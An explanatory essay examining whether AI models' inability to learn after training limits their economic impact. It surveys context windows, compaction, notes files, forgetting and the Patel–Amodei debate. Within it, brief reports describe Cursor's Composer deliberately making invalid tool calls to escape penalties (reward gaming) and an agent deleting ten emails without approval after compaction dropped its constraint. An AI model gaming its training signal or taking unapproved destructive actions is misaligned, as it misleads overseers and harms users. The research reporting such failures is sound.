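# Continual Learning as a Claimed Bottleneck on Transformative AI

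## What it means that AI models stop learning after training

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from a stream of experience without losing what it already knew. People rely on it at work. An accounts clerk who learns in the first week how the firm lays out its invoices still knows it six months later, and by then probably also knows which customers complain about the layout. The large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mostly lack this ability in the form people have it. Their developers train them and then release them, and using them doesn't change the network.

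People disagree about how much this matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the gap a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, according to Transformer's January 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn*. People who share his view expect that AI won't replace workers, or reach human-level generality, until someone closes the gap. Others think that longer inputs, written notes and broader training will work well enough, or that a proper solution is close. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly stops changing when training ends, and how much a model can still learn in other ways.

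### From pretraining to use

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in the network influences others. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the network's output. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change.

Training for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model described in a technical report by Microsoft AI (2026), followed the usual sequence, starting with pretraining. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next token more likely. Repeated over an enormous body of text, this gives the network grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance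 and cost* explains that the facts are a side effect of learning to predict text.

Next came reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the software adjusts the weights towards the attempts that earned more reward. Microsoft AI designed this stage to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. Scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further gain of the same size takes more training than the last by a constant factor. This is partly because each attempt provides little feedback. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells training tools, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21" to a mathematics problem. RL pushes the model away from the whole attempt, without indicating whether the mistake was in the arithmetic or the order of operations, which a human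 tutor would point out first.

Developers also fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples chosen to teach a subject or a style of answering. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, as pretraining and RL do.

After the developer releases the model, the software reads the weights but no longer changes them. Transformer notes that if a user tells a chatbot it did a good job, the praise has no effect on the weights. *Memento-Skills*, a 2026 paper about agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), attributes the usual practice of keeping weights fixed to the cost and complexity of constant updates. It adds that if the weights are fixed, any adaptation has to come through the input.

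A model computes each word of its answer from its weights and everything in its current input, so a few examples or a correction in the input can change what it does next. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. It works within seconds but doesn't change the weights, so the same model, given the same task the next day without the examples, behaves as if it had never been given them.

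### Where a correction goes

Suppose an accounts department uses an AI agent to draft invoices. The first draft is wrong, so someone types "Our invoices use this format" and describes the layout. That information could end up in any of four places.

The correction first enters the context window, the most text or other input that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens the window to working memory, as distinct from the data used in training, and gives its size for recent Claude models as up to a million tokens. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The correction stays in the window word for word, but it is lost when the conversation closes. Until then, the agent will probably get the second invoice right. But accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so an instruction can have less effect at the end of a long day than it had in the morning,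 even if its full text is still there.

A long task may fill the window before the conversation ends. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and controls what it sees, then usually performs compaction. It prompts the model to summarise the history so far, replaces the history with the summary and continues. The model retains the invoice format only if the summary mentions it. Both Anthropic's *Compaction overview* and OpenAI's documentation describe compaction as a standard service for developers.

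Summaries lose detail. In an extreme test, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them about 37-fold and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and reported the other 12 as lost. The summary had fewer than two characters per fact, too few to keep them all, so the result does not indicate how much an ordinary compaction loses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) is more informative because it shows which details are lost. On benchmark tasks, forcing compaction early barely changed the scores of models with million-token windows. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, though, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. Much of what users typed in those sessions was not recorded anywhere else.

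The invoice format is that kind of instruction. Nobody asks the agent whether it remembers the format, so if it lost the format, it would draft the next invoice in a different one without warning. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. The agent complied until a compaction removed the instruction. When the user then prompted it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. One remedy the researchers tested is to extract such constraints and store them separately from the summary.

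That is close to the third destination, a notes file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps a project file of instructions that users write and a set of notes that the model writes for itself from corrections and preferences. Each session starts with an empty window, into which the harness loads the project file and the beginning of the model's notes (the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index). The project file also survives compaction, because the harness reads it again from disk. The invoice format can therefore last indefinitely if a user or the model thought to write it down. However, Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced settings, and may follow either of two conflicting instructions.

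Notes do help. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers at The Memory Company turned the outcomes of an agent's past tasks, and people's corrections, into short written rules that a frozen model could look up. Success rates rose over repeated trials for both models they tried, and stayed flat without the rules. But the clerk's sense of when a customer is about to dispute a bill gets into the notes only if someone manages to put it into words. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a general trade-off in which knowledge becomes easier to write but less reliable to recall as it moves from weights to stored notes to the context window.

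Finally, the correction may become training data for a later model. This is the only one of these routes that changes the weights, but it probably won't help an accounts department. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company may train on conversations from its consumer products unless the user opts out, and by default does not train on business customers' data. Even if the correction were used, it would be a tiny part of the training data. A later model might draft slightly better invoices for everybody, but there is little reason to expect it to know this firm's layout.

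This last route can be much faster than the gap between model releases suggests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the team behind the coding tool Cursor retrained its model Composer on users' reactions and shipped a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Such a system does learn from use, which makes it the clearest exception to the rule that released models stay frozen. But it learns from its users collectively and gives them all the same new weights. At the time of writing, the Cursor team was only exploring versions tailored to particular organisations.

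### Why developers do not simply update the weights

One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training on new material changes the weights that supported them. A network spreads its knowledge across shared weights, so an adjustment that helps with a new task can damage its performance on an old one. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago. In a modern case, researchers at Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on internal company documents to make an assistant that knew the firm. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When they mixed in ordinary chat examples, so that documents made up 70% of the training data, the scores were 36% and 79%. A further stage, which used the original model as a teacher to restore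 the lost behaviour, brought them to 41% and 83%. So forgetting looks manageable, at least in a small model over one round of updates, though learning through a year of work as an employee does would involve hundreds of rounds.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a precaution that takes less compute. It trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the model trained with LoRA learned less about the company and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

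Besides forgetting, continual learning raises safety problems. Transformer points out that a model that updated on every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt on purpose, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has argued that safety tests done before release might no longer hold for a model that kept changing afterwards. The Cursor team encountered a milder form of the problem. Its pipeline at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, since those failures were not penalized. Jackson and colleagues caught and fixed this, but they had engineers watching a single model, and a separate set of changing weights for every customer would need much more monitoring.

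### Three claims that run together

People who call continual learning a bottleneck may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one can be nearly irrelevant to another.

The narrowest claim is that an AI system cannot take over a worker's whole role, as opposed to some of its tasks, unless it gets better at that particular job by doing it and keeps the improvement. Relevant evidence includes studies of how much people's productivity depends on what they learn at one employer, experiments that compare an agent's scores with and without its accumulated experience, and records of agents that have held a post for months. The claim is ambiguous about whether the model's weights must change. If a frozen model with a good notes file did a clerk's job for a year, that would refute anyone who thinks they must, but someone who only thinks the system must learn somehow could count the use of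 notes as learning. Hou and colleagues take a middle view, that notes and similar tools partly substitute for continual learning but do not yet count as it, mainly because people still do most of the editing.

A second claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, requires continual learning. Whether it does depends largely on how AGI is defined. Hou and colleagues hold that a general intelligence must update its knowledge and accumulate skills as its environment changes, which makes continual learning necessary almost by definition. If AGI only has to perform as well as people do, whether a model could achieve it by practising nearly everything during training is an open question. Comparisons between human and machine learning can help answer it, as can tests on tasks that no training programme anticipated.

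The remaining claim is that the lack of on-the-job learning *delays* transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Assessing this claim requires comparing the world as it is with one in which models already learned on the job. The relevant evidence is how fast researchers are closing the gap, what frozen models can do for the economy in the meantime, and how forecasters weigh the two. The claim about jobs could be true and the delay still trivial if a solution arrives within a year. AI could also transform the economy while leaving many whole jobs to people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks that models stuck at about their present level without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. Conversely, the lack of on-the-job learning could cause a long delay even if the ability isn't strictly required.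 This would happen if developers could instead train a model for each occupation in advance, but needed a decade to do it.

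## The argument that AI cannot replace workers without learning on the job

The claim about whole jobs owes much of its prominence to an essay about making a podcast. Patel (2025) estimated in June that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language model tools for his show. He used them to tidy up machine-made transcripts, pick out clips to post online and write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks suit language models about as well as any office work does, since they are short, self-contained and entirely text. Patel rated the models five out of ten. He was more troubled that they didn't improve with practice, however much he adjusted their instructions, and he kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

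He was arguing against a forecast by Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had been a guest on the podcast. Bricken thought that even if AI progress stalled completely, white-collar tasks were valuable enough, and data on them easy enough to collect, that companies would automate them within five years. Patel answered that if progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go. His reasons amount to four premises:

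1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. Language models don't do this. Users are stuck with the abilities a model has when they first open it.
3. Prompts, summaries and custom training don't make up for the lack.
4. A system that can't build up context may do many of a job's tasks tolerably well, but it can't hold the job.

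The 25% figure is his judgement of how this would affect employment, not a calculation. Losing even 20% of white-collar jobs would be an enormous shock, so a reader could accept every premise and still expect major disruption.

Patel explains the problem with prompts by describing an absurd way to teach the saxophone. Normally a child blows into the instrument, hears the sound and adjusts. Suppose the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to a new student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them on the first try. Better notes won't make this method work. Training on custom tasks does change the model, but Patel points out that his human editors became very good without anyone building an RL environment for each part of their work. They noticed small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked.

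One of his own examples fits the analogy badly. When he wrote essays with a model, its early suggestions were poor, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, it began to make good suggestions for the next one. The improvement was lost when the session closed. The model had quickly learned something about his taste but could not retain it. That is a narrower problem than being unable to learn, and perhaps easier to fix.

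### Slow companies as a rival explanation

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismissed as "cope" the explanation that firms made so little use of AI in 2025 because they are slow to adopt it. He argued that adopting an AI that was really like a human employee would be easier than hiring a person. Such an AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and take on whatever its other copies had learned. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a firm that has vetted one model can run as many copies of it as it likes. Since firms hire people all the time despite these difficulties, Patel reasoned that if they aren't hiring AI, it must lack something that people have. He added that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about four orders of magnitude more than AI companies' revenue.

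The revenue comparison is the weaker half of this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the company's revenue at $9–10 billion by the end of 2025, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Tens of trillions of dollars is a few thousand times that, but this is only one company's revenue, and growth of that kind would narrow the gap quickly. Revenue also understates how much AI is used. If a firm pays $600 for computing to do work that used to cost $60,000 in wages, only the $600 appears in the AI company's accounts.

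Amodei gave those figures in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where he also argued that adoption takes time. Any developer can install Claude Code, but individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before large enterprises do. An enterprise has to get it through legal, security and compliance reviews, and its leaders have to explain the spending to managers two levels down. The product is the same for everyone, so its abilities don't explain the delay. Patel granted that this might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei said he didn't believe current models were basically AGI.

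Their positions are therefore closer than the word "cope" suggests, since both think AI lacks some capability. The comparison with hiring supports that view but doesn't show which capability is missing. Employers also wouldn't hire an agent that clicked the wrong button once in every fifty attempts, however well it learned from its manager.

### How much of a worker's value comes from learning

Patel's best illustration that the share is large is a dinner conversation with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides,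 and then another for the next small task that only that laboratory has. People are useful because they can do such tasks without a training pipeline, once a colleague explains what to look for.

One of Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to the June essay, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is that Patel generalises from an unusual job. Patel is an exceptional performer whose work depends on taste, and Mowshowitz thinks most white-collar hours are not spent on work like that. Patel partly answers this in the December essay, arguing that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median worker overstates the model's value. Both could be right, but Mowshowitz's objection is strong against the 25% figure, because that figure is a share of employment and so depends on how many people do routine work, however much value the best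 workers produce.

Mowshowitz's remarks about training support Patel's argument more than he may have intended. Many employees cost their firms money for years before they become profitable, and an American doctor needs college, medical school and a residency that hospitals run at a loss. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little under half of that learning done on the job. The estimate came from Claude, so it deserves little weight, but the remarks as a whole fit Patel's view that learning is a large part of what employers pay for. They also limit what Patel can infer from his own hundred hours of experience, because that is only two and a half working weeks, and he wouldn't judge a new editor after so short a time.

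Patel's contrast between raw intelligence and learning also has a problem of wording. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, observes that many people count the speed at which someone learns a job as part of intelligence. In humans, that speed correlates closely with performance on short problems such as those in IQ tests, while models are worse at learning a job than at solving such problems. If so, the contrast describes models fairly well but people rather badly.

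### A missing ability or a weak one

Few participants deny that models are worse than people at learning on the job. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026), a position paper with 24 authors, calls today's large pretrained models fundamentally limited in continuous operation. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a growing sense that continual learning is among the largest gaps between humans and AI. Greenblatt, however, disputes that the gap is one of kind rather than degree.

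His guess is that a person learning a job mostly notices that something went well or badly, and then changes a good deal on the strength of that one case. Sometimes a colleague points it out. Often the person just looks at the result and judges it. An AI system could do the same with reinforcement learning, taking its reward from users' feedback and from its own verdict on its work. Greenblatt thinks this would count as the deliberate, adaptive process that Patel says RL isn't. It would currently go worse than human learning for two reasons:

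- **Self-verification.** The system has to judge correctly whether its work was good, and its judgement has to survive being the target of training. A model rewarded for satisfying its own standards will tend to find outputs that satisfy them without being good, much as Cursor's Composer learned to fail in a way that its training pipeline ignored.
- **Sample efficiency.** People get a lot out of each experience, partly because they work out what caused the result. Models get less, and this hurts most when feedback is rare.

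Greenblatt thinks AI systems fall short on both as a matter of degree and are already improving. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably have been enough for the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

If Greenblatt is right, Patel has less reason to expect a long wait for a new idea. But even if models differ from people only in how efficiently they learn, that difference could still keep them from learning a job. If a human editor needs to hear once that the host dislikes jump cuts, and a model needs to hear it a thousand times, no podcast will supply enough corrections. Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, over three thousand times as much. If models could learn as efficiently as the best people, using a similar amount of computation,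 existing hardware would be enough to make them vastly superhuman almost at once. Since that had not happened, either models learned less from each experience or learning as well as people do takes far more computation. Greenblatt also agreed with Patel that mass automation of white-collar work would need further AI progress, so he disputed Patel's diagnosis more than his conclusion.

Greenblatt's other objection is that on most useful tasks, other weaknesses limit AI before the inability to learn on the job does. In mid-2025, agents writing software on their own couldn't match a person given three hours, which he attributed to their being bad agents or generally confused. If he was right, better memory alone would not have fixed the problem. Later events in programming support his view. Willison (2026) reproduces a February post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote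 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy credited better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity, and didn't mention learning from experience. Coding agents thus became much more useful while the limitation Patel worried about remained. Learning may well become the limit as the other faults disappear, and Greenblatt allowed that it could already be the limiting factor for Patel's podcast tasks.

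### What a model gets from reading a codebase

Patel and Amodei's sharpest exchange was also about programming. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase (all of a project's source code) is not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code, and neither is the model's not having worked at the company for a year. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves. Patel suggested that this was peculiar to programming, where the codebase acts as "an external scaffold of memory", and doubted that many other jobs have one.

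Amodei took this as a concession. If the codebase contains what an engineer needs to know, a model that reads it into its context window immediately has what a new hire might take six months to learn. The employer has little reason to care whether that counts as learning. Patel admitted that he didn't know what to make of this, and cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but worked more slowly.

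Amodei sells the product, and his account of the complaints is an impression. His argument doesn't depend on that account, though, and it seems right. If the knowledge a job requires is written down, a worker who can read all of it needs to learn much less on the job. But it is unclear how much a codebase leaves out. In an example from Patel's June essay, he and Claude Code had worked out an optimisation together, and after a compaction the agent undid it because the summary left out the reason for it, which wasn't in the code either. Mowshowitz, who has had the same problem, recommends putting the reason in a comment beside the code, as programmers already do for each other. He wasn't sure this worked yet, but thought it should.

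According to Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for training models, coding agents also explore the same codebase again in every session, while a person has a rough mental map after a task or two and stops exploring. Repeating this work mostly wastes computing if it takes a few minutes, but it becomes a handicap when the map depends on things that reading doesn't reveal, such as which module breaks whenever someone changes it.

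Mowshowitz's advice about comments also weakens Patel's reply. Code has an external memory partly because programmers spent decades building habits and tools for writing things down. Other professions had less reason to do this because colleagues could remember what they had learned. A firm that wanted to use AI for claims handling or video editing would have a new reason to keep such records.

### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

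Mowshowitz thought much of Patel's complaint was a "Skill Issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs taught the model Patel's style, Patel could save a set of them, choose the best and load them at the start of every session. This answers the essay-writing example well, because notes about prose can include the prose itself. The saxophone is an odd analogy for that task, since written notes about playing an instrument leave out its sound and feel. Mowshowitz adds that the student in Patel's analogy has unrealistically poor resources. A real user can supply hundreds of thousands of words, let the model build its own tools, and start again with the same student in the same state of mind as often as he likes. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work and the right equipment he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly. He may be right, but that would take a project, and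 Patel's complaint was that his employees could learn without one.

Amodei thinks that long contexts, together with the broad skills models gain in training, may be enough for most of what people want from AI. Reading a million words would take him days or weeks, so he considers a model's adapting to a million tokens of input something like human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". Patel pointed out that his editors' knowledge accumulates over six months, and asked why anyone should expect contexts of 10 or 100 million tokens when users report that models get worse as the input grows. Amodei called this an engineering problem that requires developers to train models on longer inputs and find the memory to serve them. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives him some support, reporting that context lengths had grown 30-fold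 a year and that models were getting much better at using them. However, it also predicts that very long contexts will need a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms before they are fast and cheap enough.

A longer context window may not solve the problem. A discussion in the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* compares reading a context to choosing among hypotheses. The model can use the input to identify which of the possibilities it can already represent is true, but if none of them is, more input doesn't help. This seems a serious obstacle to mastering a new science from notes, but probably a small one to learning how a particular podcaster likes his interviews edited. A model trained on much of the internet has been exposed to many people's tastes, and his is likely to be some combination of them.

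A simpler problem with notes is that the model has to ignore irrelevant ones. *When Memories Get Good* describes earlier models bringing up stored notes in conversations where they weren't relevant. The open model Kimi K2.5 still did this, while Claude didn't bring up an irrelevant note about apples. The post predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough.

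Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the demand that models learn as people do. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he compares the industry to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are rushing from the Wright brothers' machine to an airliner. He argues that language models reason, though not like humans, and that they will likewise learn continually by other means as developers give increasingly capable systems more context. He also doubts that replacing workers should be the aim, and says it isn't a requirement for AGI. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines AGI by human-style learning, but it leaves open whether an employer would get better transcripts in six months. On that question, Lambert mainly offers the observation that ChatGPT's memory had become far better for him.

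Mowshowitz expects that even if models stayed as they were, firms would eventually reorganize work around what the models can do, rather than give up on AI because it fits badly into jobs designed for people. For example, a firm might assign the parts of its clerks' work that need long familiarity to two people and leave the rest to software. Most of the clerks would lose their jobs, even though no AI would have taken over a clerk's whole job. Patel's inference that a job will survive if AI can't hold it assumes that jobs will keep their present shape, but jobs have often changed in the past.

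### Six months as a video editor

Patel said his video editors spend months learning what the audience likes, what he likes and how to weigh trade-offs. He asked Amodei when a model would be able to learn as much on the job as an editor does in six months. Amodei guessed one to three years. He described a system with full control of a computer that would study the earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people say about the show online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He thought unreliable computer use was one obstacle, though scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had risen from around 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter. Patel replied that even if a model used computers perfectly, he couldn't hand over the job, because he would still have no way to help the model get better at it.

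Much of what an experienced editor knows can be found in existing records. Comparing the raw recordings with the finished episodes shows every cut the editors made, and audience figures and comments give some idea of how well each episode was received. A model could go through all of this material, which a new human editor would never manage, so Amodei's comparison with the codebase holds up well here.

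Other knowledge has not been recorded but could be. The old edits don't show why a digression stayed in one episode while a similar one was cut from another. Patel may have told an editor the reason in conversation. He could write such reasons down, answer a model's questions about them, or mark up a dozen good and bad cuts, as Mowshowitz suggests. This would take time, but so does teaching a person. As with all such notes, a compaction might drop the instruction, or the model might apply it where it doesn't belong.

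The rest of what an editor needs to know exists only in practice. Some of it is taste that Patel can recognise but can't put into words. Examples will convey part of that, as his rewritten paragraphs did. But an editor also learns by trying things, perhaps a colder opening or a longer silence after a hard question, and watching how viewers respond. No file contains this knowledge in advance, because it doesn't exist until someone tries these things. To acquire it, a system would have to choose what to try, judge whether it had worked and apply the lesson to later episodes. If the show came out weekly, six months would give it 26 episodes to learn from, with the guest, the topic and the news changing every time. Greenblatt says current models do worst in these conditions.

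So the two sides disagree mostly about how much of the job this last part makes up. Patel's own ratings are weak evidence that it is smaller than he thinks. In June 2025 he gave models five out of ten on a group of tasks that included finding clips, and by February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven for the clips. These are rough impressions, but if the improvement was real, it came from newer models that had learned nothing about his show. Patel has not changed his mind. In a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes the AI companies as betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skill, and complains that they throw away their most valuable data.

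### What would test the premises

How much of a worker's value comes from learning on the job is an empirical question, at least once we decide whether quick learning counts as intelligence. If Patel is right, experienced people who change employers should at first be much less productive than established colleagues with the same general skill, and the gap should take months to close. If newcomers catch up in a week, most of what they needed was knowledge they already had or could read in the employer's files.

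Researchers can more easily measure whether models improve with experience, because a model, unlike a person, can take the same test with its memory wiped. To settle Greenblatt's question about degree, they would also need to give people the same series of tasks with the same feedback, then repeat the comparison with successive models to see whether the gap between models and people shrinks.

Something like a trial period could test whether notes are enough. Patel could, on the same day, hire an editor and set up an agent that keeps notes, give them equal attention for six months, and have judges rate their cuts without knowing who made them. A second agent could have its weights fine-tuned on his corrections, as Greenblatt proposed. If the agent with notes did as well as the human, Patel's critics would be right. If only the fine-tuned agent did, Patel would be right about notes but wrong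 that custom training is too clumsy. Mowshowitz and Greenblatt predicted that their remedies would work but reported no trial of them on Patel's tasks.

Nobody can test the 25% figure directly, because AI progress didn't stop in June 2025. The closest available test is to follow firms that keep using one fixed model after better ones appear. These firms should soon run out of new uses for the model if Patel is right that missing abilities hold back adoption, but should keep finding them for years if the delay comes from legal reviews, old software and managers' habits.

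## The separate abilities that continual learning combines

Greenblatt attributed the gap between models and people to models judging their own work poorly and learning too little from each experience. Improving at a job also takes several other abilities, some of which have little to do with memory. If AI systems lack only one of these abilities, a single discovery could turn today's models into workers that learn on the job. But if they lack several, researchers will probably fix some before others, and AI will learn some jobs long before the rest.

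### What a clerk does about a late payment

Suppose an accounts clerk sends invoices to a hospital that always pays three weeks late. Nobody has complained, so she first has to notice that something is wrong. Then she has to rule out other explanations, such as the hospital being short of money or the invoices going to the wrong office, to find that the hospital's software holds back any invoice without a purchase order number. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, figure out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. The clerk does the first two when she notices the late payments and finds their cause, and only then does she have something useful to remember.

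She works this out after only two late payments, so she is learning from few examples. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* calls "sample efficiency" a crude label for several intertwined capabilities, and asks whether learning to drive in a few dozen hours is the same skill as spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem. Earlier learning also helps. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and Infinite Faculty considers this cumulative learning the weakest part of continual learning in current language models.

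The hospital's next invoice isn't due for four months. The clerk has to remember the lesson until then and recall it without a reminder when she fills in the form. She also has to know not to ask the bakery for a purchase order number. An AI system can store a lesson and still fail to use it. *What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?*, an overview of research on memory systems, reports that agents with near-perfect scores on static memory tests failed badly in MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark where each session depends on earlier ones.

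In spring the hospital installs new software that doesn't need the number. The clerk now has to revise what she knows about the hospital by dropping the rule and keeping the rest. She also has to keep her old skills, such as calculating sales tax, as she learns new ones. Sources disagree about how hard this is for neural networks. Infinite Faculty argues that larger, pretrained models forget less, and that a network often still holds the knowledge it seems to have lost. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting got worse as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights, but also one showing that some knowledge that seems forgotten can be recovered. Perhaps both are right about the models they describe, since seven billion weights is small by current standards.

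The clerk also turns explicit rules into fluent skill. After several hundred invoices, she can spot a wrong one at a glance, without going through her rules one by one. The last ability is exploring when no one gives feedback. Nobody can tell her how to get slow customers to pay, so she phones some of them instead of sending a second reminder, then compares the results.

### Experience, weights and everything else

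*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, comes with a formal definition that covers both notes and training. Each update has the form

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the model's weights before update *n*, and $s_n$ is whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and past cases. The experience $e_n$ includes records of what the agent did and any feedback it received. The update rule $U_n$ turns these into new weights, a new outside state, or both. For a frozen model, only $s$ changes.

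If an agent writes "the hospital needs a purchase order number" in its notes, it changes $s$. Fine-tuning on the firm's old invoices changes $\theta$, as does the Cursor team's retraining of Composer every few hours. Retrieval reads $s$ without changing it, as the harness searches the store and puts what it finds into the context window. Searching a fixed manual therefore isn't learning under this definition, but adding each solved case to a library for later use is. Test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights while processing an input, contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the adjustment.

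A correction that stays in the context window and disappears with it changes neither $\theta$ nor $s$. Other definitions are broader. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* counts learning within a session as the first of three levels, below storage outside the model and changes to the weights. The distinction is also less sharp mathematically, because Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that part of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can process examples in its input as if they had altered some of its weights. But the effect lasts only while the examples are in the input, so whether we call it learning makes little difference to whether a model could hold a job.

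The equation specifies where a lesson can be stored, but not whether the lesson is good. An agent that wrote "hospitals never pay" in its notes would still satisfy it. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats persistent updating during use as roughly a yes-or-no property, and efficient learning and not forgetting as matters of degree. *Continual Learning Exam* also ranks systems by how much of their learning they direct themselves. On the lowest of its five tiers, predefined rules determine what an agent learns from and when it updates; on the next, the agent makes those decisions while it works. Claude Cowork and Codex, two commercial agents, have such rules and show signs of making some of the decisions themselves. The clerk is above the lowest tier, because she noticed the late payments without being asked.

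### Why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divided it into ten abilities worth ten points each. They scored storing memories separately from retrieving them. To test storage, a model might have to repeat a phone number after 48 hours' worth of other experience, or keep using the Oxford comma a week after a user asked for it. GPT-5's total score was 57, up from GPT-4's 27, but both models scored zero on storage, which the researchers called perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

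The rules of the test explain much of this result. Each memory test had to run in a new session with external tools switched off. A frozen model therefore had nowhere to keep the phone number, unless the testers allowed it some built-in memory, which the rules neither permit nor forbid explicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues were strict because they regarded long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", which use a model's strengths to hide a weakness. They expected long contexts to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks, and suggested a module that continually adjusts the weights instead.

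Since then, notes files have become a standard part of coding agents, and a notes file can hold a phone number for ten years. By October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* could assume that agents with frozen weights would carry notes from one task to the next, and it tested whether they could do a series of connected assignments. The best agent passed just under half of the levels. A storage score of zero therefore poorly describes the systems people now use, even if it still describes a frozen model on its own. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected the remaining progress toward AGI to require mostly ordinary research and engineering. Saving notes to a disk is ordinary engineering, and it has largely dealt with storage, but agents still have trouble using what they have stored.

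*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalysed the scores using averages that don't let strengths make up for a missing ability. GPT-5's ordinary average for working memory was 43.8 out of 100. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, was 1.9, because the model scored zero on one of the four parts. Learning at work probably resembles the geometric mean. If an agent notices 80% of its mistakes, correctly explains 80% of those, stores 80% of the explanations and recalls 80% of those when needed, it benefits from only about 41% of its mistakes. Perfect storage would raise that to 51%.

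### What each mechanism can supply

The table compares the clerk's nine abilities with the four main ways in which a model can use experience.

| Ability | Context window | Notes | Retrieval | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | Can check work against feedback in view | Can hold a checklist | Can find similar past failures | Can train checking habits |
| Finding the cause | Can reason over the whole attempt | Record the conclusion | Can supply cases to compare | Limited when one reward covers a whole attempt |
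| Learning from few examples | Strong | Strong if words can express the lesson | Strong if a similar case exists | Usually weak |
| Storing for months | No, unless the session stays open | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless later training overwrites it |
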